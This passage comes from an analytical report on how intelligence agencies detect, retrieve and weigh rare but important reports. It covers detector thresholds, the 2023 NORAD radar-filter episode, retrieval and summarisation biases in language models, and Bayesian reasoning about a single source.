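| False alarm rate | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Important items found | 19 | 10 |
| False alarms | About 5,000 | About 100 |
| Share of flags that matter | 0.4% | 9% |
| Review time | About 418 hours | About 9 hours |

With the loose threshold, the system finds nine more important items, but reviewers spend about 409 more hours, or 45 hours for each extra find. That is a reasonable use of time if a miss could mean an attack, but too much if it would only make a paragraph in a routine report slightly worse. The agency cannot tell which threshold is right without knowing how much harm a miss would do and how many hours its reviewers have.

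Suppose reviewers have 100 hours. If they take flags from the loose list in random order, they will get through 1,200 and find only four or five important items, fewer than with the strict threshold. If they start with the highest scores, they will finish the strict list in about nine hours and can spend the rest of their time on lower-scoring flags. An agency with too few reviewers should therefore rank its flags by score, although the item it most needs may be near the bottom.

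Another approach limits the expected share of flags that are false. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is no greater than k × q / m, where q is the target share and m is the number of items. It then flags the k items with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that, with conformal p-values, this keeps the share of false flags within the target on average. But to flag about 20 items in a million with a target of 10 per cent, the agency would need p-values as low as about 0.000002. Since a conformal p-value can never be lower than 1 / (n + 1), where n is the size of the reference set, that set would need roughly half a million items.

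Published test results can obscure the base-rate problem. Researchers usually report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unusual item scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. AUROC stays the same whether 20 items in a million are unusual or 200,000 are. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) considers measures based on precision, the share of flags that are correct, to be particularly informative when unusual inputs are rare. An agency buying a detector should ask for its precision at the base rate the agency expects.

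### Why odd items are often unimportant

A detector can be very precise at finding unusual items and still find few that matter. The World Bank's *Anomaly Detection in Development Data* describes a system that checks more than 1,400 economic and social indicators for 217 economies. Statistical detectors, including z-scores and isolation forests, routinely flag thousands of values in each review. An unusual value may come from a typing error, a war, a pandemic, or a new census. The bank treats identifying the cause as a harder problem than detecting the value.

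Angdembay likewise warns that an alert about a worker is not evidence of misconduct. A day's score may be high because the day was unusual for that worker, because the worker is unlike the people in the training data, or because the log contains fields that are hard to predict. These possibilities had a large effect in tests on simulated logs with 70 insiders. Each log contained a profile of the worker and a list of activities. An insider's days of misuse scored higher than the same person's normal days 68 per cent of the time when the score covered both, and 85 per cent of the time when it covered only the activities.

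The usual test for such detectors gives this weakness little weight, because it compares days of misuse with normal days from all workers. In Angdembay's data, 99.53 per cent of those comparisons were between different people. A detector can therefore do fairly well by recognising unusual workers, even if it is poor at recognising the day one of them copied the files. An intelligence agency could make the same mistake with sources. If one informant writes in an unusual style, a detector may flag all of that person's reports, including routine ones.

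Dangerous items can also look ordinary. A shipment of missiles might arrive on the usual ship, on the usual day, with correct paperwork for refrigeration units. Every method described above would give it a low score unless the missiles changed something the software measures, such as the weight of the crates. More measurements help, but each one adds ways for a harmless item to look odd. The agency therefore needs to search for specific signs of missiles as well as for unusual items. Both methods may miss the same important item or flag the same false one, so an item's credibility needs a separate assessment.

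### Where tests for unfamiliar inputs fail

According to Li and colleagues, the tests that use an existing model have a more basic weakness, because a classifier learns only the differences that help sort its training images into categories. They trained one on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, so it represented them in much the same way. A detector based on the distance between those representations got an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

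Li and colleagues tested how well any distance-based detector could perform by training a separate classifier on larger models' internal representations of images labelled as familiar or unfamiliar. A real detector would not have such labelled examples in advance. Even this classifier could not clearly separate the two groups on difficult sets of images, which suggests that the models had not kept the information needed to tell them apart.

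Some of the remaining errors came from irrelevant features. When Li and colleagues kept only the features that best identified one kind of unfamiliar image, the AUROC of a Mahalanobis detector rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But features chosen for one kind of image could make the detector worse at finding other kinds. An agency would have the same problem, because it would need to know in advance what kind of unusual input to expect.

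Tests based on confidence fail for a different reason, which is that a model can assign low confidence to a blurred picture of something familiar and high confidence to something absent from its training data. The translation model might confidently render the dockworkers' nickname as "missile" because nothing in its training data suggested another meaning. Li and colleagues argue that larger models, more data and combinations of methods do not solve this problem, because uncertainty about which label to choose is different from evidence that no label fits.

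Their argument is strongest for classifiers that choose from a fixed list of labels. They also found limitations in generative models. However, an agency that has examples of the unusual items it fears could avoid part of the problem by training a detector directly on them.

Improving the underlying model may not improve the detector. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 image classifiers with the same design but different training, using eight sets of unfamiliar images. The classifiers' accuracy on familiar images did not reliably predict how well the detectors worked. Many detectors did well on classifiers trained in the standard way, which researchers normally test, and worse on those trained in other ways. An agency that replaces its image model with a more accurate one should therefore test the detector again before relying on it.

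### Using language models to explain flags

Reviewers could work faster if software explained why an item was unusual. In the World Bank system, a language model receives each flagged value with its definition and the surrounding data. It proposes a cause, with evidence and a confidence level, and a person then approves, rejects or corrects the explanation. The bank keeps this step separate from detection, so it can change the detector without replacing the rest.

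Recent tests suggest that such explanations need close checking. *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (2026) asked five language models to interpret anomalies in data recorded over time, such as faults on a single disk. The best model scored only 0.20 for judging how critical an anomaly was and 0.24 for identifying its type. The first score is particularly relevant to an intelligence agency because a reviewer with too many flags would most want to know which are serious.

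*SmartBench* (2026) compared language models' explanations of smart-home anomalies with explanations written by people, using 100 anomalies that were odd in any circumstances and 100 that were odd only in context. Most models gave a valid explanation less than 70 per cent of the time. The best, Gemini 3, reached 74 per cent on the first group, and results were noticeably worse on the second. Another language model marked the explanations, and newer models may do better. Still, the drop is worrying because most intelligence anomalies depend on context, as with a missile that is routine at a naval base but may be unusual elsewhere.

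A wrong explanation could do more harm than no explanation. If the assistant calls the port message a probable transcription error, a tired reviewer may close the flag without listening to the recording. Reviewers should therefore treat the explanation as a suggestion that needs checking, and the audit trail should show whether anyone checked it.

Researchers have also looked for explanations inside the detector. Angdembay identified five patterns of internal activity, called features, that were more active on days of misuse than on other workers' days, then removed them. This made the detector worse at predicting what workers did on days of misuse, but compared with a control change, the removal had no more effect on those days than on normal ones. The features helped the detector predict behaviour in general, so it would be wrong to call them signs of misuse.

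The size of the effect also depended on the control, which was meant to be as similar as possible to the removal while leaving the features intact. There are several reasonable ways to measure similarity. Angdembay estimated that in 33 of 34 runs with seven language models, a small change to the measure, at most 18 per cent of the gap between two standard measures, would erase the difference between the removal and the control. When Angdembay made changes of that size, at least 58 per cent of the difference disappeared or the result reversed. An agency that accepts such an explanation should ask how its supplier chose the control.

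### The radar filters of February 2023

The effect of changing a detector's settings became public in 2023, when American fighters shot down four objects over North America in eight days. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that monitors the continent's airspace, relies on radars that also pick up birds and weather. In a Pentagon briefing on 12 February, transcribed as *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs* (2023), its commander, General Glen VanHerck, said operators remove this clutter by setting "velocity gates" that filter out slow objects, and can also filter by altitude. Filtering out slow objects made sense for a system designed to find bombers and missiles, but it can also remove balloons, which move at the speed of the wind.

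NORAD had missed Chinese surveillance balloons before. Erickson's (2023) summary of an earlier briefing, *Gen. Glen VanHerck, Commander, North American Aerospace Defense Command*, counts four that nobody detected in real time. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes VanHerck as saying "we did not detect those threats" and reports that the intelligence community had found them. These statements do not show that the speed filters alone caused these misses.

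In January 2023, NORAD again learned of a balloon from another organization. *Revisiting the February 2023 Incidents Concerning High-Altitude Objects over North America* (Glesby and Lackenbauer, 2025) reports that U.S. Indo-Pacific Command gave the warning on 27 January. NORAD's radars in Alaska detected the balloon the next day, according to the Heritage Foundation (2024). A fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February.

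NORAD also adjusted its filters to show smaller and slower objects. Fighters then shot down an object over Alaska on 10 February, another over the Yukon on 11 February and a third over Lake Huron on 12 February. This looked to many people like a wave of incursions. Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, said there was "some sort of pattern", though his defence minister declined to call it a pattern.

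American officials gave a different explanation. Melissa Dalton, an assistant secretary of defense, said on 12 February that closer scrutiny and enhanced radar "may at least partly explain" the increase. VanHerck attributed the increase to the new filter settings and added that operators were on heightened alert. The next day John Kirby, a White House spokesman, said that one reason for seeing more was "because we're looking for more" (CNN, 2023). On 16 February President Biden said there was no evidence of a sudden increase in the number of objects in the sky (White House, *Remarks on the United States Response to Unidentified Aerial Objects*, 2023).

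The official account is convincing but incomplete. In DefenseScoop's *Post-balloon saga, US defense leaders ‘know a lot more’*, the Air Force secretary said the military had detected "thousands of other objects" since it changed the radars' sensitivity. But the filters and the level of alert changed at about the same time, and the public statements don't include a count that separates their effects. If NORAD kept the raw radar data from before the change, it could estimate the effect of the filters by applying the new settings to that data. An intelligence agency could do the same after changing a triage threshold if its audit trail includes the date of the change and the items that fell below the old threshold.

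Officials never established exactly what all three objects were. Biden said they were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers. Searchers found no debris in Alaska or the Yukon, although Glesby and Lackenbauer think the Yukon object was probably a small balloon from an Illinois hobby club. Wreckage on the shore of Lake Huron probably came from commercial weather equipment. Officials decided to shoot because the objects were at altitudes where they could endanger airliners and because surveillance could not be ruled out, not just because the objects were odd.

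The Lake Huron object also shows how uncertain a radar record can be. On the evening of 11 February, fighters looked for a radar contact that had crossed from Canada into Montana. They found nothing, operators lost the track at sunset, and NORAD called the contact an anomaly. Hours later an intermittent contact appeared further east. VanHerck thought it was probably the same object but had not confirmed it. The object NORAD shot down the next day may therefore have been the one it had called an anomaly.

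NORAD has since changed how it checks unusual tracks. Its operators used to dismiss a poor-quality track quickly if it coincided with bad weather or a bird migration, according to Task & Purpose's *After dubious shootdowns, NORAD now checks with balloon hobbyist groups*. They now examine such tracks more fully and look at websites where hobbyists post their balloons' positions. NORAD detects about a dozen hobby or weather balloons a week, and has identified at least one by using a website and talking to its owner, without sending a fighter. NORAD flags more tracks with the lower threshold, but outside information makes them much easier to resolve.

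### Evasion and flooding

An adversary who knows a detector's settings can avoid triggering it. Biden said the new rules for responding to unidentified objects would remain classified to avoid giving enemies a "roadmap" for evading American defences. Secrecy helps, but an adversary can also learn the settings by experiment. It could send harmless objects at different speeds and heights and see which ones attract a fighter jet. Someone who suspects that an agency is reading messages could vary the wording and watch for a reaction at the port.

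Conformal p-values limit false alarms among ordinary items but do not guarantee that the detector will catch an unusual one. If smugglers copy the wording and timing of ordinary messages about fish, their message will get an ordinary p-value.

A patient adversary can gradually change what a detector treats as normal. Many detectors update their baseline from recent data so that lasting changes don't keep causing false alarms. If traffic at the port starts at 40 lorries a day and the daily number grows by one each week, it will reach 60 in 20 weeks without any week looking very different from the one before. The agency can guard against this by also comparing new data with a fixed reference set from an earlier period, though it will then have to review more harmless changes.

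Flooding has the opposite aim, which is to create more flags than anyone can review. Hobby clubs' balloons generally cost between $12 and $200, while the missile a fighter fired over the Yukon cost about $400,000. Fake messages are cheaper still. In the example of a million items, an adversary who added 5,000 odd but harmless messages would double the number of flags at the loose threshold. If all the messages were odd enough to pass the strict threshold, the number of flags there would rise from 110 to 5,110. The agency might then raise the threshold further, which would hide more of the items that matter.

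Many similar fake messages can also make a real one look less unusual. If 500 fake messages mention missiles at the port, a detector that learns from recent data may start to treat the subject as normal, and an isolation forest will need more cuts to separate any one of them from the rest.

Software can group near-identical flagged messages so that a reviewer opens only a few from each group. A sudden increase in one group may also be a sign of deception. An adversary who expects this sampling could hide a genuine order among the copies, so reviewers should choose some messages from each group by provenance, such as an unusual sender or channel, because wording is easier to copy than the history of a long-established account.

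## How rare items drop out of filters, retrieval and summaries

A detector may flag the message about missiles at the quiet port, but the flag doesn't help an analyst whose search assistant never returns the message. Several automatic steps between the radio receiver and the finished product drop some material, without anyone deciding to discard a particular item. Even if six steps each independently kept an odd report 90 per cent of the time, the report would get through all six only 53 per cent of the time.

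### Duplicates, noise and translation

Agencies receive many copies of the same material, so software removes items that closely match one already on file. Suppose a routine message and the port message each contain 12 different words, and differ only in that the routine one has "fish" where the port message has "missiles". They share 11 of 13 distinct words, so their similarity is 85 per cent on a common measure. A filter with a threshold of 80 per cent would treat them as copies and keep the first to arrive, which would probably be the routine message.

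Grouping similar messages can hide an unusual one too. *Summaries as Centroids for Interpretable and Scalable Text Clustering* (2025) describes a method that represents each group of texts by a short summary. In one example, two people asked about booking train tickets and a third wanted to cancel a ticket and get a refund. The summary was "Questions about booking train tickets," which left out the third request. Allowing the summary to list subtopics partly solves this.

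Removing duplicates can also help an odd item appear in the search results, where copies would otherwise take up places. The National Security Agency's system, described in The Next Wave, removed redundant passages and had a language model check the rest for relevance before it wrote an answer. The article does not report how often either filter removed something useful. A relevance check could easily reject the port message if the analyst had asked about fish exports.

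Translation can make a dangerous message look ordinary. If smugglers call missiles "tuna", an accurate translation produces a message about tuna at a fishing port, and every later step will handle it as routine. A translation model may also omit an unfamiliar dialect word and produce a fluent sentence with no visible gap. The agency should keep the original text searchable, so that a linguist who learns the code word later can find the old messages.

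### Why a search ranks some items low

Many RAG systems search by meaning and return the passages whose numerical representations are closest to the question's. According to *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), this works badly for rare names and serial numbers, because those representations often capture what type of thing a passage mentions but not which one. A search for one missile's serial number might return passages about other missiles. A keyword search would find the exact number but could miss a name that two translators spelled differently.

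Search models can also rank a sentence higher because it contains the expected answer. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) tested eight search models on questions with pairs of sentences that differed only in the answer. For a question about a man's citizenship, one sentence named India, the expected answer, and the other named Bulgaria. The sentences in each pair address the question equally well, so a neutral model would rank the expected answer higher in about half the pairs. Qwen3-Embedding-8B did so in 94.6 per cent of 1,000 pairs, and DPR, a much older model, in 62.5 per cent.

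In a harder test, the expected answer appeared in a sentence about something else, such as where the man died. Qwen3-Embedding-8B ranked this irrelevant sentence above the one about citizenship 65 per cent of the time. These rates apply only to short artificial sentences where the model already favoured the expected answer, so they would probably be lower in an agency's files. But when Avigad and colleagues used natural text and questions with several correct answers, every model tended to rank the familiar answers higher. If a search model associates fishing ports with fish, reports about fish may get a similar advantage over the port message.

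Some subjects are hard to find with almost any question. Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *With Argus Eyes*, placed the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article among 799 unrelated ones and searched for it using related subjects. Contriever, an older search model, ranked the right paragraph in its top 50 only about 11 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for random ranking. Newer models such as ReasonIR-8B did much better but also had blind spots. Taghavi and colleagues used the numbers that represented each item to predict fairly well which ones would be hard to find, so an agency could look for blind spots before its analysts start using a system.

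A document's form also affects whether a search finds it. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, found that search models favoured short documents, information near the beginning, repeated names and exact word matches. When a document without the answer had several of these features, the models chose the document with the answer less than 10 per cent of the time. The transcript of a long phone call with a single remark about missiles near the end would lack most of these features.

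### Fifty reports and ten places

Suppose an agency holds 50 reports about the port from the past month. Forty-nine describe routine cargo, and the other is the message about missiles. A search assistant passes 10 of the 50 to a language model.

If the software picked 10 reports at random, it would include the message 20 per cent of the time. Ranking by similarity instead returns the same 10 reports whenever the analyst asks the same question. If the question is "What cargo did the port handle this month?", all 49 routine reports may rank above the message. If the question is "Are there weapons at the port?", the message will probably come first. The analyst is therefore most likely to see the message if they already suspect what it contains.

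| How the software fills the 10 places | Chance that the message gets in | Chance over five searches |
|---|---|---|
| At random, with a new sample each time | 20% | 67% |
| By similarity to the question about cargo, with the message in 50th place | 0% | 0% |
| By similarity to the question about weapons, with the message in first place | 100% | 100% |
| Eight by similarity to the question about cargo, two at random from the rest | 5% | 22% |
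| Eight by similarity to the question about cargo, two that differ most from those eight | High, unless two stranger reports take the places | No higher |

Random selection works well here only because the set is small. If the agency had 50,000 reports, a random sample of 10 would include the message 0.02 per cent of the time, and most of the sample would be useless to the analyst. Random selection makes more sense as a check on a set the analyst has already narrowed by place and date.

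Raising the limit from 10 to 20 would not help a message in 50th place, and the benefit of a higher limit usually shrinks as the limit grows. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026), a search by meaning found a passage with the answer for 8.7 per cent of questions when it returned one passage, 19.5 per cent when it returned 10, and 22.9 per cent when it returned 20. The rates are low partly because the collection held only about 2 per cent of Wikipedia. Merging true copies can help more than raising the limit. If only 12 of the 49 routine reports were distinct, a limit of 13 would be enough to include those 12 and the message.

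### Long inputs

Current models can read far more than 10 passages, so the agency could give the model all 50 reports, but the model might still make poor use of the message. In 2023, researchers found that models used information in the middle of a long input less well than information at the beginning or end, an effect known as "lost in the middle".

A document's position now matters much less for simple lookups. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models 20 documents and moved the one with the answer between five positions. In English, accuracy varied by 2.1 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 6.8 for a very small model. In Arabic, it varied by only 1.2 points for GPT-5.2 but 6.2 for DeepSeek-V4, so an agency should test position effects in the languages it uses. National Security Agency researchers also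 found little effect when they shuffled the 20 passages they gave to GPT-4o. An AI judge preferred the summary from the ranked order 31 times and the one from the random order 28 times, with 61 ties.

Models can still do worse on an item in the middle of a long input when the surrounding text resembles it. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) put a school maths problem either at the end of an input or in the middle, among other unanswered maths problems. Four recent models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, scored 16 to 56 percentage points lower when the problem was in the middle. Each score came from only 50 problems, so the figures are rough.

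Some of the errors may have occurred because the models solved the wrong problem. In tests of five older models, 76 per cent of wrong answers to the problem in the middle position matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems. A model that reads 50 similar messages about deliveries could mix up their details in the same way. With short inputs, adding a second copy of the problem at the end restored accuracy to within 4 points of its usual level, but an agency can do this only for an item it already knows is important.

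Harder questions cause models more trouble than long inputs alone. *SCOUT* (2026) reports that leading models are nearly perfect at finding one planted fact but do worse when the evidence is implicit or scattered. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The leading models did well on several simple tasks, but their performance fell sharply as the tasks became harder. Asking whether any of 50 reports contradicts the others is probably closer to the harder tasks, because the model has to compare the reports without a specific fact to search for.

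### When most sources agree

A model may read the message and still leave it out of the answer. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave four models yes-or-no questions, each with about nine web documents that disagreed. The models' answers matched the majority of the documents 68 to 73 per cent of the time. Following the majority is often sensible, because several independent sources are usually better evidence than one.

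But repetition also influenced the models. When Naphade supplied only documents that opposed a model's initial answer, paraphrases of a single document changed the answer in 70 to 77 per cent of cases, compared with 63 to 68 per cent for distinct documents. However, when distinct documents did change the answer, it took fewer of them. Even so, if the 49 routine reports all came from one harbour log, a model could easily treat them as 49 reasons to ignore the intercept.

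Even a slight imbalance can matter. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, used questions with two correct answers. One document supported the first answer, and one to three supported the second. As the number supporting the second answer rose, Llama 3.3 70B (a 2024 model) became less likely to give both answers, and its accuracy fell by up to 8 per cent.

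Newer models still have difficulty with disagreement between sources. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B conflicting documents on 100 contentious questions. In the models' answers, 51 to 54 per cent of the claims were supported by some documents and contradicted by others. Telling the models to give a balanced answer lowered this share by less than two percentage points, and a stronger instruction made Qwen3-32B slightly worse. All three models are fairly small, and larger ones may do better.

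The loss is harder to see in summaries of large collections. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, summarised 1,000 people's opinions on each of two questions. Software scored how well the summary represented each person's view, from 0 to 1. Scores for people who thought they held a minority opinion averaged up to 0.08 lower than everyone else's, while randomly chosen groups differed by only 0.001 to 0.002. The gap is modest, and the software agreed only moderately with human readers, but the gap appeared for every model.

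A summary can also remove an exception by making a general statement too broad. "The port handles fish and cement" is a reasonable summary of 49 reports, but a reader would take it to mean that the port handles nothing else. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the original scientific texts. In a direct comparison, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalisation as summaries written by people. Of the models tested, newer ones tended to do worse than older ones. The smoothing that Singha Roy and colleagues found in GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 suggests that the problem persists.

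These losses could make analysts' conclusions more alike. Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University warns in a June 2026 research note for the CIA's in-house journal that generative AI may push analysts towards the most common interpretation. Pfaff argues this without testing it in an experiment, but the mechanism is plausible. If two offices use the same assistant and it leaves out the same message, both may conclude that the port is harmless. A decision-maker could then mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

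### Remedies and the noise they add

One remedy is to reserve places in search results for reports that differ from the others. *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries* (2025) tested a related method. Software extracted key points from each document and selected a relevant and varied set, which a language model then summarised. The resulting summaries covered the sources better than those produced by a single request to summarise everything. If an agency reserved two places in each of 1,000 daily searches, analysts or models would have to read 2,000 unusual passages a day, many of them garbled transcripts or irrelevant documents. That may be acceptable for important judgments, but not for every routine question.

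A separate search for contrary evidence is more focused. To collect documents, Naphade searched the web for a positive and a negative version of each question, and found at least one supporting document on each side for 84 per cent of them. The questions were deliberately controversial, so the rate would probably be lower for questions about a port. Such searches also tend to return weak evidence for almost any claim, and they depend on someone thinking of the right alternative. A search for weapons would find the port message but could miss a report of a chemical leak.

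Search can also improve if the agency adds a short explanation of each obscure name to the index. Taghavi and colleagues added explanations from Wikipedia and raised the average score for ranking quality by 1.7 to 6.8 points out of 100 on three sets of tests. This made the index larger, though replacing the original documents with expanded versions also worked. The agency should keep the originals and mark the added text, or an analyst could quote an explanation as part of an intercept. The method also needs a reference work that covers the name, which is unlikely for a new code word.

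An agency could require every summary to list reports that disagree with its main conclusion. Asking for balance has produced weak results, which suggests that an instruction alone will not be enough. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) proposes a stricter procedure in which the model records a verdict on each retrieved document and classifies any conflict before it answers. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) uses a measure of conflict to decide whether the system should answer directly, explain the disagreement or decline to answer.

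Software can also check for conflicts after the model has answered. The automatic check by Liu and colleagues found 90 per cent of the conflicts in their test set and raised a false alarm for 2.3 per cent of claims that had no conflict. If 50 of 1,000 claims had conflicting evidence, a check with those error rates would find 45 of them and wrongly flag about 22 of the other 950. A reviewer could manage that many false alarms. Like the removal test, the check cannot cover a message that the search left out.

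Other systems give each document its own AI agent, so a lone report at least gets a separate reading. *MODS* (2025) collects the agents' contributions in an outline before summarising them. The system by Wang and colleagues has the agents debate. It raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on ambiguous questions from 51.5 to 63 per cent, but with 10 documents and three rounds of debate it could need 33 model calls instead of one. It aims to remove claims the debate does not support, and Wang and colleagues consider it better to omit an uncertain answer than to include a wrong one. That is reasonable for general questions, but an agency trying to warn of an attack would often prefer to see the uncertain report.

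Pfaff recommends using several AI models together with human judgment. Suppose three models each miss the port message 40 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, all three would miss it only 6.4 per cent of the time, but if they missed it for the same reason, the figure would still be 40 per cent. The second case may be closer to the truth, because all eight search models favoured expected answers and all 18 summarisers represented minority opinions less well. An agency would probably gain more by combining different methods, such as keyword search and search by meaning. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, however, combining these two found slightly fewer answers in the top five than search by meaning alone.

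The last remedy is to show analysts what the system left out. The National Security Agency's prototype display highlights only the source statements that the summary used, so an analyst can look through the rest for anything important. Most of those statements deserved to be left out, and few analysts will have time to read them all. A shorter notice would add almost no noise: "The assistant read 10 of 50 reports about this port from this month." It is unclear how often analysts would open the other 40, but they would know that a finding of "no sign of weapons" was based on only 10 reports.

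## How much weight one unusual report should carry

If the search assistant does return the message about missiles at the quiet port, the analyst must decide how far to believe a single report of something that has never happened there. Probability theory offers a way to work this out, and the answer depends heavily on where the report came from.

### Bayes' rule for a source that may be wrong

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

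odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if missiles have arrived than if they have not. Suppose that before the report, the analyst put the chance of missiles at 1 per cent, or odds of 1 to 99. A sound source would report missiles 90 per cent of the time if they had arrived (a = 0.9) and 0.1 per cent of the time if they had not (b = 0.001). The likelihood ratio is then 0.9 / 0.001, or 900. Multiplying the original odds by 900 gives odds of about 9 to 1, or a chance of about 90 per cent.

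But the analyst cannot be certain that the source is sound. "Source" here has to cover everything between the port and the English text, including the speaker, the recording, the transcription and the translation. Let r be the chance that all of this is sound, and q the chance that an unsound source would report missiles whether or not there were any. The formula becomes:

likelihood ratio = (r a + (1 − r) q) / (r b + (1 − r) q)

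With r = 0.8 and q = 0.1, this is 0.74 / 0.0208, or about 36. The chance of missiles is now about 26 per cent, which is "unlikely" in ICD 203's terms.

Counting cases shows why the figure falls so far. In 100,000 such situations, 1,000 would involve missiles, and 740 of those would produce a report. The other 99,000 would produce about 2,059 false reports, 1,980 of them from unsound sources. Most reports of missiles would be false, even though most sources are sound. The report should also make the analyst more suspicious of its source, because the chance that the source is unsound rises from 20 to 71 per cent.

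The possibility that the source is unsound also limits how much weight any single report can carry. Even if a sound source never raised a false alarm (b = 0), the likelihood ratio would rise only from 36 to 37. An analyst can get a firmer answer by investigating r and q rather than b, for example by asking a linguist to listen to the recording.

The formula assumes that an unsound source is equally likely to report missiles whether or not any are there, which may not be true of a deceiver. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that an adversary controls the channel, and that this adversary would send such a message 90 per cent of the time when the port was empty but never when missiles were there. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.11, so the message is evidence against missiles.

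### A second report, or the same report twice

A second, independent report of the same quality multiplies the odds by 36 again, raising the chance of missiles from 26 to about 93 per cent. If the second report has the same origin as the first, the chance stays at 26 per cent. The reports can look identical in both cases, so the analyst needs a record of where each one came from to tell the cases apart.

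The agency must also have processed the reports independently. Two dockworkers who have never met might each mention the cold-storage units by their nickname. If the same translation model turns both remarks into "missiles", the reports will agree because they share a translation error, even though both dockworkers were honest.

Many reports are partly dependent, as when two dockworkers each saw something but also talked to the same foreman. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a standard formula for sources whose errors follow a normal distribution, in which k sources with correlation ρ are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, two reports are worth 1.33 independent ones. Applying the formula loosely to the port gives a chance of about 54 per cent, roughly midway between the answers for a copy and for an independent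 report.

Shao and colleagues calculated the exact value of yes-or-no reports in a simple model where each report was right 65 per cent of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth as much as 1.70 independent reports when their correlation was 0.3, and 1.27 when it was 0.6. Even modest correlation therefore removes much of the value of extra reports.

Copying is common in open sources. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9 per cent had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because many copies would have fallen outside the sample. Most of the genuine copies examined were news agency stories or articles shared between titles with the same owner.

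Software is good at finding copies only when they keep most of the original wording. The detector that Metales and colleagues used linked 92 per cent of lightly edited reprints to the original, but none of the versions that three language models had rewritten. A test for whether an article introduced new names separated these rewrites from independent reports very well, but it identified only 17 per cent of the ordinary articles that journalists had based on a shared source. An agency should therefore record a report's origin when it collects the report, because it may not be able to work out the origin from the text later.

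### If the probabilities are guesses

Nobody knows these probabilities. No agency has figures for how often missiles arrive at fishing ports, for example, and a result such as 26 per cent could make a guess look scientific. The table therefore shows the results for other plausible values, with a and b unchanged.

| Chance before the report | r | q | After one report | After a second, independent report |
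|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 4% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 3% | 56% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 26% | 93% |
| 5% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 65% | 99% |
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.01 | 86% | Over 99.9% |

The objection is right about the 26 per cent. It would rise to 50 per cent if the starting chance were 2.7 per cent rather than 1 per cent, if r were 92 per cent, or if q were 3 per cent. Few analysts could rule out any of these, so a finished product should not give the figure without a range.

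In every row, the report makes the presence of missiles several times more likely than before, so the analyst should not discard it. Unless the source is a deceiver, the formula raises the probability whenever a sound source is more likely to report missiles when they are there than when they are not. One report never justifies the flat statement "Missiles have arrived at the port", because even the most favourable row leaves a 14 per cent chance that it is false. A second report adds far more if it is independent than if it copies the first, since a copy leaves the analyst with the figure in the fourth column.

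The calculation also shows which guesses are worth debating. Changing b from 0.01 to 0.0001 moves the answer only from 21 to 27 per cent, but the starting chance matters a great deal. Two analysts who start at 0.1 and 5 per cent will be at 3 and 65 per cent after reading the same message, and they can see that they disagree about the port rather than the source. An analyst who refuses to use numbers still has to make these judgments, but colleagues will find it harder to see where they disagree with that analyst.

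### Doubting the report or doubting the expectation

When a report conflicts with what an analyst expects, either the report or the expectation could be wrong. Statisticians face the same problem with outliers, and can either discount the outlier or revise the model. Their choice often depends on what they assume about the tails of a probability distribution, which determine how likely extreme values are.

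Suppose the port usually receives 40 lorries a day, with a standard deviation of 5, and a report of today's number typically has an error of the same size. An error of 60 lorries is practically impossible under a normal distribution, which has thin tails, but rare and still credible under a heavy-tailed one. Beginning in 1979, the British statistician Anthony O'Hagan developed much of the theory of what happens when a report conflicts with prior expectations. Broadly, whichever of the two has the heavier tail has less influence on the resulting estimate.

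The table gives the most probable number of lorries under three sets of assumptions. The heavy-tailed distribution is Student's t with three degrees of freedom.

| Number reported | Thin tails for both | Heavy tail for the report's error | Heavy tail for the port's traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 60 | 50 | 45 | 55 |
| 100 | 70 | 42 | 98 |

If past experience and the report's possible error are both modelled with thin tails, the estimate falls between the expected and reported numbers, however far apart they are. A report of 100 lorries produces an estimate of 70, a number that neither the report nor past experience supports. The estimate's calculated uncertainty is also the same as it would have been if the report had matched expectations.

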